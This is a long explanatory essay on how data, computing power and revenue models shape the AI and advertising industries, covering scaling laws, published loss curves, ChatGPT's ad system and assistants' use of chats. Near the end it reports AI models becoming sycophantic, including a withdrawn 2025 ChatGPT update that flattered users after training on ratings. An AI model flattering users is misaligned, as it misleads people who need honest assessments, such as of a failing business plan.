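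The figure is much lower than the losses in the cookie experiments, partly because most of the publisher's visitors agreed to tracking, so it lost much less data. The publisher also ran its own advertising system, which made it easier to use its own data instead of other companies'. The study therefore shows that this publisher could comply with the law cheaply, but it doesn't show that the publisher could have managed without tracking.

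The GDPR also seems to have affected companies outside advertising. The economist Mert Demirer and co-authors found that companies responded by storing less data and doing less computing. We would expect this if data and computing power are useful mainly in combination, as they are in the scaling law for language models. The finding also suggests that many companies held data worth keeping only while it was cheap to do so.

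Apple's 2021 permission prompt removed far more tracking data than the GDPR removed for the publisher in Wang's study. In the app data that Laub and colleagues collected in 2023, advertisers could track only 17% of people on Apple devices, compared with 91% on Android. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that major advertising platforms lost more than $140 billion in market value after Apple's change. That figure reflects investors' expectations, and share prices also move for other reasons.

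Tracking remained valuable to advertisers after the GDPR and Apple's prompt. In the European part of the 2023 app data, ads shown to people whom advertisers couldn't track sold for 23% less than ads shown to people they could. In 2016, before both changes, the difference on websites was 18%. We would expect the gap to have shrunk if companies had found equally good substitutes for the data they lost. But one figure covers apps and the other websites, so we can't tell from them whether the gap would have been larger without the substitutes.

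Companies looked for substitutes. Some publishers encouraged visitors to log in, which gave the publishers an identifier that doesn't depend on cookies. Ad companies developed other identifiers, including some based on people's email addresses. One publisher in the CMA's review tested such alternatives in several regions, and in the median region they reduced its loss of revenue by nine percentage points. Others relied more on the content of the page to choose ads. That method requires no records of the reader, so a company that adopts it manages with less data about people, whereas one that switches from cookies to email addresses collects much the same data in a different way.

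Meta could not make Apple's users agree to tracking, so it spent heavily on computing power to try to predict more from the data it still had.

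## Computing power: what companies spend and what it buys

After Apple's 2021 permission prompt cut off much of Meta's offsite data, Meta told investors it expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. In February 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that advertisers were getting over 20% more conversions (purchases and other results) than a year earlier, and presented this as a benefit of the company's work on AI. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of the extra computing power, because Meta was also showing more ads.

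### Larger models for choosing ads

Two papers by Meta researchers come closer to measuring the return on computing power. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai and colleagues (2024) treated a person's actions on a platform as a sequence, like the words of a sentence, and trained a model to predict the next one. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters and improved results in live tests by 12.4%. The new design's accuracy kept rising as the researchers increased training computation about a thousandfold, while models of the older design levelled off. The older design could not make use of more computing power, so testing it alone would have wrongly suggested that computing power had stopped helping.

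Extra computation can bring very small gains. In *Wukong* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that quadrupling the computation a model did for each example reduced its prediction loss by only about 0.1%. That may still be worth paying for, since Zuboff reported that researchers at Bing valued a 0.1% gain in accuracy at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Suppose each quadrupling of a platform's computing bill improves its forecasts by 0.1%, and each 0.1% is worth $200 million a year. The platform could sensibly raise its bill from $10 million to $40 million, and then to $160 million. Quadrupling it again would add $480 million to the bill and earn $200 million, so the platform should stop at $160 million, even though more computing would still improve its forecasts.

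Meta introduced a much larger ads model, GEM, in 2025. According to the company's engineering blog, GEM raised conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of that year. GEM is too large to run every time someone opens the app, so Meta uses it to train smaller models, which then choose the ads. Meta later said that a new design had doubled the benefit of adding a given amount of data and computing power. If so, the new design gave Meta a stronger reason to add more of both.

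### Meta's capital spending

Meta's annual results show how its spending on data centres, chips and other equipment grew relative to its revenue.

| Year | Revenue | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $118 billion | $19 billion | 16% |
| 2022 | $117 billion | $32 billion | 27% |
| 2023 | $135 billion | $28 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $165 billion | $39 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $201 billion | $72 billion | 36% |

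Meta's spending in this table has more than doubled as a share of its revenue. Cheaper chips can't explain that increase, although cheaper storage could explain why a company holds a hundred times as many records as it used to. In January 2026, Meta forecast that it would spend $115–135 billion that year, more than half of its 2025 revenue.

The drop in 2023 came after investors lost patience with Meta's costs and its share price collapsed. The company then laid off thousands of people and cut back its building plans, although its objective had not changed and its models were still improving.

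The increase pays for more than better ad predictions. Meta attributed the growth it expected in 2026 both to its core business and to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit it set up in 2025 to build more capable AI. The accounts do not divide the spending between the two or separate the chips that train models from those that run them.

The capital expenditure of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was $91 billion in 2025, or 23% of its revenue, and at the start of 2026 it forecast $175–185 billion for the year. It is hard to tell how much of this serves Google's own predictions, because Google also rents out computing power to other companies. Their demand would give Google a reason to build data centres even if it had no prediction objective.

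### The arithmetic of scaling laws

Language models are a better test of what computing power does for prediction, because developers train them, at least at first, on a prediction objective alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

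Developers measure these predictions by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in the test.

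The best-known early measurements are in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither data nor model size was the bottleneck, the loss followed a simple formula, in which *C* is the amount of computation:

*L* is proportional to *C*^(−0.05)

The exponent is tiny, so large increases in computing power buy small reductions in loss.

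| Increase in computation | Loss compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 97% |
| 8 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| About 1 million times | 50% |

Increasing only the data or only the parameters, with the other resources plentiful, cut the loss slightly more. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, and their exponent for data implies that doubling the text would cut it by about 6%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also puts the effect of each doubling at only a few percent.

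The measurements covered a very wide range, and the researchers saw no sign of the curve flattening at its upper end, but they noted that it must flatten eventually because the loss cannot reach zero. The last row of the table is therefore an extrapolation that may be too optimistic. The later formula from the first section includes a floor, *E*, and no model's loss can fall below it. If the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0, no amount of computing power will halve the loss, because only 0.3 of it is avoidable.

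*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses an exponent of about 0.35 for both model size and data. If a developer increases both together, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 52 times as much computation. In the example, this would lower the total loss from 2.0 to 1.85.

### How much data a larger model needs

A developer with more chips also has to decide how much more text to use. The 2020 study recommended using most of any increase in computing power to train a larger model. By its formula, a developer with a thousand times the computing power should train a model about 155 times as large on only 6.5 times as much text.

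Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reached a very different conclusion, based on training more than 400 models: model size and data should grow at the same rate, so the same thousandfold increase calls for 32 times as much of each. The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

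This greatly increased the amount of text that a developer with a given number of chips had reason to want, although the objective had not changed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, notes that other teams have also found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at roughly equal rates. However, one of those teams found that a model of a given size needs less text if the text is better. A company can therefore respond to the rule by collecting more text or by selecting it more carefully.

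### Why a small fall in loss can be worth the price

Customers mostly pay for the work a language model finishes, and success at long tasks can rise much faster than accuracy at each step. A company may therefore have reason to buy eight times the computing power for a 10% lower loss. Few companies would do so if customers paid in proportion to how well models predict text.

Diminishing returns in prediction do not have to mean diminishing returns in revenue. Suppose an AI system must get a hundred steps right to finish a task and has a 2% chance of failing at each. It will finish about 13% of its tasks. If the chance of failing at each step falls by a tenth, to 1.8%, it will finish about 16%, which is nearly a quarter more finished work. This is only an illustration, because pretraining loss is not the same as the chance of a mistake, and the relationship between the two varies from task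 to task.

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's earlier models, but for most customers the improvement was not worth the cost of running it. OpenAI released the model, which was much larger than its predecessors, in February 2025. It charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and within months it withdrew the model from its service for developers in favour of a cheaper one.

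Companies had meanwhile found another way to make models more capable with computing power. After pretraining, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as math problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This stage can use a great deal of computing power but hardly changes how well the underlying model predicts text.

The figures in the next table come from Jared Kaplan's article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), as reported by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

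| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Among Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

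By 2025, a prediction objective in the strict sense was no longer the only source of pressure on these companies to buy more chips, and perhaps not even the main one. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so a developer that stopped gaining from better text prediction would still have a use for more computing power.

### The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published

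For years outsiders could only guess whether pretraining was still improving. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that, except for GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. After GPT-5.2 it fell quickly.

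Cotra and Denain estimated the change for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

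GPT-4o gave the correct next token in the code a geometric average probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it about 47%. The faster rate can't last long, because it would bring the loss to zero in less than five years, and code can't be predicted with certainty.

Prediction had not reached saturation at the end of 2025, though it could easily have looked as if it had. The record doesn't show exactly what caused the plateau. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. On this account, technical trouble caused the plateau and the sudden fall is a one-off recovery, which seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace.

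There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. thezvi also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts it.

The loss of Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026, though the acceleration was less dramatic, which is some evidence against a pure artefact. It went from 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

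Neither record measures the marginal return on computing power. Raschka wished OpenAI's chart had shown training computation instead of the date on its horizontal axis. If the exponent from 2020 applied to OpenAI's code, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 31 times as much computation. OpenAI may have used much less if better methods accounted for part of the improvement.

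Capability scores show no matching acceleration in 2026. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation from three METR researchers. Models differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering, for instance to reason through a problem, and improving this skill can raise test scores even when the loss stays the same. OpenAI's gains may have come mainly from this skill in some years and from better prediction in others.

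### Better methods and the demand for chips

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports him saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and not just from more computing power. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that, since McCandlish said "most", the largest models may have used more.

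More efficient methods may only slightly reduce the number of chips a company needs, according to the profit formula from the section on economic models. Suppose the revenue lost to errors falls with computation as slowly as the loss did in 2020, with *b* = 0.05, and a new algorithm makes every operation as useful as ten were before. This has the same effect as a tenfold fall in the price of computation. The company should then want about nine times as much useful computation, which takes only about 10% fewer actual operations, so almost all of the saving goes into a better model.

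The same formula implies that tenfold growth in the revenue at stake would raise the best level of spending about ninefold, while greater efficiency alone would not raise it. If the formula is roughly right, companies are spending more because they expect AI to earn much more, and they could be wrong about that.

Some training methods may also improve efficiency more in large runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Such a discovery would give a company with many chips a new reason to buy more, but would help a company with few chips very little. The need for data moved in the opposite direction in search, where Google's newer ranking models needed far fewer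 user records.

The computing power used in a single training run is a poor guide to how many chips a developer wants. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, yet he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心. Developers also need it for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. Running a thousand experiments to find a better method can use more computing power than training the final model.

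### Training models and answering requests

Serving customers also uses chips, and it can take more computing power than training. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. If a company trains a model on a trillion tokens, serving customers will therefore have used about as much computing power as training once the model has processed three trillion tokens for them.

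At the scale McCandlish mentioned, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, using the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Serving the model would have used as much computing power as training it after about 55 trillion tokens, roughly three times the number it was trained on. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the real figures differ, but the three-to-one ratio still roughly holds.

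Diminishing returns affect training more than serving customers. Training a better model brings a smaller improvement each time, but the thousandth customer's request takes about as much computation as the first and may bring in as much money. Demand for chips to serve customers therefore stops growing only when the company runs out of customers who will pay more than the chips cost.

The cost of serving users also influences which models companies train. The Chinchilla paper notes that a smaller model costs less to run. A company with many users may therefore prefer to train a small model on more text than the scaling laws recommend, accepting some loss of accuracy for a given training budget to save money on every answer.

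### What holds companies back

Money is the most obvious limit, but outside finance lets companies build before they have earned the cash. In October 2025 Meta arranged for funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to take an 80% stake in a $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana, and Meta will rent the data centre. Lenders and investors can refuse, however, and Meta's retreat in 2023 shows how quickly their mood can affect Meta's plans.

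A company with enough money can still run short of electricity and buildings. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's biggest problem had become a shortage of power and of finished data centres near the power, rather than chips, and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. A company in that position would acquire more computing power if it could.

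Existing laws don't limit how much computation a company may use, but California and New York impose extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, because many capable models are now trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The developers have begun to discuss limiting themselves, for safety rather than cost. In late November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pachocki proposed that each company commit to limits based partly on pretraining loss, and exceed a limit only after it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

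Kaplan supports limits but doubts that loss is a good basis for them. A company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, because customers pay for what the finished model can do rather than for low loss. He also expects that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to start from smaller models and use much more reinforcement learning. They would keep using their chips, much as advertising companies that lost cookies switched to identifying people by their email addresses.

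## What AI assistant companies collect and why

A company that runs an AI assistant pays for computing power every time the assistant answers a request. It can recover the cost through subscriptions, usage fees, advertising or commissions on sales. Each source of income gives it a different reason to attract more users, improve the model or learn more about each user.

### What each source of income rewards

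If an answer costs the company one cent, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and asks 300 questions costs it $3. One who asks 3,000 costs it $30, so the company loses $10. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers that July, and said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage.

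A subscription business therefore does best with customers who value the assistant but use it moderately. A better model attracts these customers, and they may stay if the assistant remembers earlier conversations, since they would have to explain themselves again to a competitor's assistant. This is closer to Doctorow's lock-in than to Zuboff's extraction imperative, and a few pages of notes on each customer might be enough to create that lock-in.

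AI companies that charge by the token welcome heavy use because it brings in more revenue. Most of this revenue comes from software developers and businesses, who want the work done well and often don't want their supplier to learn from confidential documents.

Knowing about the user is more directly valuable when a company sells ads. If a free user asks for 1,000 answers and clicks on one ad worth $3, the company spends $10 and earns $3. It would need four such clicks to cover its spending, so choosing ads better could turn a loss into a profit. Commissions work similarly, except that the user has to buy something. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting people buy products inside ChatGPT and charging the merchant a fee. A 3% commission on a $100 pair of shoes would also bring in $3.

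| Source of income | Effect of heavy use | What another fact about the user may add |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Raises costs but not income | A reason not to switch |
| Usage fees | Raises costs and income | Little, unless it improves the work |
| Advertising | Raises costs, and income if people see or click ads | A better choice of ad |
| Commission | Raises costs, and income if people buy | A better guess at what they will buy |

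Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, the service had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million subscribed to the Plus or Pro plan. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, and its computing cost an estimated $9 billion or more. Free users may become subscribers, and their conversations can help train models, but most of them brought in no money directly until OpenAI sold ads.

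### The growth of advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called advertising in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced its plan to test ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The test began in the United States on 9 February for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

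Advertisers at first paid per thousand views. In May, OpenAI introduced payment per click and a website where businesses could buy ads themselves (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By 31 August, less than a year after it began selling ads, OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers and annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The annualised figure is one month's revenue, roughly $83 million, multiplied by twelve (Rijo, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, 2026).

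Fast growth does not show that the ads worked. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several days before the announcement, advertising agencies publicly complained that they saw no results from the ads. OpenAI has since publicised better results. For example, WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer with ChatGPT ads than with search ads, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). But a measurement company attributed those customers to the ads, and some of them might have joined anyway. OpenAI is exploring experiments that compare regions, which could show how many customers joined because of the ads.

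OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost*. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). With that many users, $100 billion would mean $83 a year from each, compared with less than a dollar at the August rate. Meta earned about $57 in 2025 for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users. OpenAI cannot close a hundredfold gap by adding users, because there are not enough people. It would need to show more ads or earn more from each ad, and better predictions would help it earn more from each ad.

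For now, a shortage of advertisers may matter more than a shortage of data. OpenAI has signed deals with two advertising software companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unused space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. More data about users would not help fill that space if no advertiser has submitted a suitable ad.

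### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT where to sleep in Lisbon on Friday for under €40. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system chooses an ad. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model reads the chat and suggests ads. Other parts of the system check whether each ad is eligible and relevant and whether people are likely to respond to it. An auction then sets the position and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction.

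The search engine in the first section had to estimate from past clicks whether a searcher would prefer the hotel or the hostel. Here the user has named a budget in the conversation, so the ad system may not need a long history. But it needs more computing power, because a language model has to interpret the conversation.

If a user has left ad personalisation on, OpenAI says its system may also choose ads using past chats, saved memories and the ads that the person hid or clicked. A separate setting excludes past chats and memories. With personalisation off, people still see ads, but the system chooses them using only the current conversation and basic context, such as language and general location.

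Past chats should help most in choosing an ad when the current chat contains little information about the user's interests. A request for a packing list could lead to an ad for almost anything, but if the user mentioned a toddler last week, the choice is narrower. Google introduced interest-based ads in 2009 for the same reason.

OpenAI has reported that its ads have become more relevant, but it has not said how much of the improvement came from past chats. It could estimate this by no longer using past chats to choose ads for a random group of users in one country. Its European launch could also provide some evidence, though much weaker, because personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. A simple comparison with the United States would be misleading, since prices and advertisers differ. Comparing Europeans who later accept personalisation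 with those who refuse would be unreliable for the same reasons as the cookie studies.

### What advertisers send back

When someone clicks an ad, OpenAI adds a code to the address of the advertiser's page. If the advertiser has installed the OpenAI Pixel, a script much like Facebook's, the Pixel saves this code in a cookie for 30 days. OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel* lists what the Pixel can report, including page views, products added to a basket, and orders with their price. The Conversions API sends the same kind of information from the advertiser's own server, so it also covers purchases that the browser does not report.

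Sometimes the code is missing, for example because the person clicked on a phone and bought on a laptop. The advertiser can then send a hash of the customer's email address or phone number. A hash is a string of characters that anyone can compute from the address or number but that is hard to turn back into it. A company that already has the address or number can compute the same hash and recognise the customer. The Pixel's automatic advanced matching feature finds these details in forms on the website and hashes them for the advertiser.

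OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* advises advertisers to send all the events they are permitted to share, including those without a click code. This lets OpenAI match more purchases to clicks and estimate some that it cannot match. OpenAI can therefore also receive records of purchases by people who never clicked one of its ads.

The Pixel's cookies, unlike DoubleClick's, belong to the advertiser's website, so they cannot by themselves track a browser from one site to another. A hashed email address can link a person's visits to different sites because it is the same on each one.

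According to its developer documentation, OpenAI does not currently use Pixel data to personalise ads for individual users, although advertisers can already opt events out of any such use in future. Its European privacy policy allows it to use information from advertisers, such as purchases, to help show more relevant ads. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI could learn that people who ask about marathons often buy a certain shoe without recording which of them bought it. But the policy permits more than the company currently does.

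OpenAI's pricing has given it a reason to want this information. Asad Awan of OpenAI told AdExchanger that charging per click would encourage the company to improve its relevance and targeting. Zuboff saw the same link between payment and accuracy in Google's early auctions. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI next offered campaigns that aim for purchases instead of clicks, and gave early access to advertisers who had already set up the Pixel or the Conversions API. In effect, it offered a better product in return for data. Meta's experiments with offsite data suggest that this exchange can benefit advertisers too.

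Advertisers can also upload lists of customers by email address, phone number or Google advertising ID, and show ads only to them, exclude them or bid more for them. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires at least 25,000 matched users for every use except exclusion, so an advertiser cannot single out one person. PPC Land (2026) compares the feature with one that Meta built for Facebook years earlier, and notes that OpenAI was introducing it about three months after its first ads. Older platforms had already shown which data was useful, so OpenAI did not have to discover this itself.

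OpenAI's terms require advertisers to collect the data in the lists they upload themselves, and bar them from getting it from data brokers, whose files Facebook used until 2018. The rule doesn't show that broker data would be worthless for choosing ads in ChatGPT, since the likely harm to OpenAI's reputation is reason enough to refuse it.

### OpenAI's limits on advertising

OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers will not see conversations and that it will never sell users' data to them. It also promises always to offer a way to avoid ads. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and less access to tools such as image generation. These lower limits reflect the cost of computing, since OpenAI gives more free use to people who see ads.

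These promises restrict who sees the data and what it may affect, but they don't limit how much OpenAI collects. A company could keep all of these promises and still use every conversation a person has had with its assistant to choose that person's ads.

OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. A company paid for ad views can earn more when people stay longer, if the extra ads cover the cost of the extra answers. Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's claim without knowing which measures it uses to train and test its models.

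Companies need data about their users to apply some limits on advertising. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. To identify these accounts, it uses a model that considers the user's stated age, when they use ChatGPT, how their use changes over time and the general topics they discuss.

OpenAI's advertising rules have changed as its ad business has grown. In January, it said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. It still excludes conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, but it now accepts some health and financial companies as advertisers. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August. A bank's ad beside a question about holiday budgets would not break the original promise about sensitive conversations. But OpenAI's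 promises are less than a year old and could still be dropped, as DoubleClick's promise to keep browsing and identity apart was in 2016.

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as conversations with a business's own AI agent that start after a person clicks an ad. A person who tells the agent their shoe size and budget knowingly gives the advertiser information that an ordinary click would not reveal. These ads therefore collect data as well as use it.

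### What Meta, Google and Anthropic do with conversations

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise the ads and posts they see. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or political views to choose ads, and it excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first. Meta could already predict an interest in hiking from likes, follows and purchases made elsewhere. Its decision to use chats as well suggests that it expected them to improve its predictions, but it has not published an estimate of how much.

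Google has more personal data than any new assistant company could quickly gather. In January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a person's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. In Google's example, someone at a tyre shop asks about their car, and Gemini works out the model and finds the number plate in a photo. It can do this only because Google holds years of the person's photos. As with rare search queries, nobody knows in advance which data will matter. Google says it does not train Gemini directly on people's inboxes or photo libraries, though it does train on some prompts and answers.

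Anthropic wants chats to train its models rather than to sell advertising. In August 2025 it began asking people on its free, Pro and Max plans to let it train on their conversations, which it had not previously done by default. The switch on the consent screen was on by default. Anthropic kept the chats of those who agreed for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refused. Business customers were exempt. In February 2026 it promised to keep Claude free of advertising, as Rijo also reports. A company can therefore want more data about its users' requests even if it never sells ads, although what it learns about programming or writing from one person's chats can improve its answers for everyone.

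Jennifer King and co-authors (2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats, and the researchers found that the policies often left out essential information. These companies have very different sources of income, which suggests that advertising was not the main reason for training on chats. Because the study examined only policies, it could not determine how much of this data the companies used or whether it improved their models. It also predated ads in ChatGPT. In April 2026 OpenAI changed its US policy to mention purchase data from advertisers, according to PPC Land.

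### What a longer history adds to an answer

A little information about a user can considerably improve an assistant's answers. *LaMP* (2023), by Alireza Salemi and co-authors, tested language models on tasks such as writing a headline in a particular journalist's style. When a model received a few relevant examples of the person's earlier work, its results improved by an average of 12% without extra training and 23.5% with it. The baseline was a model given no personal information, so the study does not show how much additional examples would help a model that already had many.

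*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) came closer to measuring such a marginal return, though with documents instead of personal histories. Giving GPT-3.5 fifty documents instead of twenty raised its accuracy at answering questions by only about 1.5%. When the useful document was in the middle of a long input, GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than with no documents. *LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) found a similar problem with conversations. Assistants' accuracy dropped by about 30% when they had to remember facts across a long series of chats. Newer models handle long inputs much better, so these figures probably overstate the problem today.

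Even if a model never overlooked anything in its input, long inputs would still cost more. If a million tokens of input cost $1, adding 100,000 tokens of past conversation to a request costs ten cents, ten times the price of the whole answer in the earlier example. Finding the 500 most relevant tokens and adding only those costs a twentieth of a cent, plus the cost of the search. Storage is also cheap, and any old chat could contain a fact needed to answer a later question, so an assistant company has reason to store far more than its model reads.

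More history can also make answers worse in ways that a better memory does not fix. Google warned that, given hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course, Gemini may infer that the user loves golf, when they were there because their son does. Another hundred photos would strengthen the mistake, but the user could correct it in one sentence.

Shomik Jain and co-authors studied a more serious effect in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested whether this context made models more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. Most models did become more sycophantic, and short profiles of the user, like those that assistants keep as memories, had the largest effect. With such a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's excessive agreement rose by 45%. Some models also became more agreeable when the added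 conversation did not come from the user, so part of the effect may come from long inputs in general.

A sycophantic answer harms a person who wants to know whether their business plan will fail, but they may like it and come back. An assistant company that predicts satisfaction from users' ratings could then mistake the harm for an improvement. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter people. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. More data of this kind would have helped OpenAI predict ratings more accurately without making the answers more useful.

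These studies measure the quality of answers, but a user's history could have quite a different value for choosing ads. An old chat about a broken boiler may be useless for answering a question about pasta, but a boiler installer might pay well to advertise to that user.

### Whether models need their users' conversations

A company can also train better models with data that does not come from its users. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and co-authors taught a pretrained model to behave like an assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. In a separate test on a smaller model, sixteen times as many examples brought no clear improvement, but more varied and better-written examples did. For the one skill of answering in a helpful form, increasing the number of examples appeared to stop helping early.

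Reinforcement learning can work without human examples when a computer can check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and trained R1-Zero this way on problems in subjects such as mathematics. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The training used a lot of computation but no conversations with customers.

Companies pay people to write and grade training material when no automatic check exists. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals for this work, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. Developers also license text. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Developers would probably not pay this much if free chats could supply everything they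 needed.

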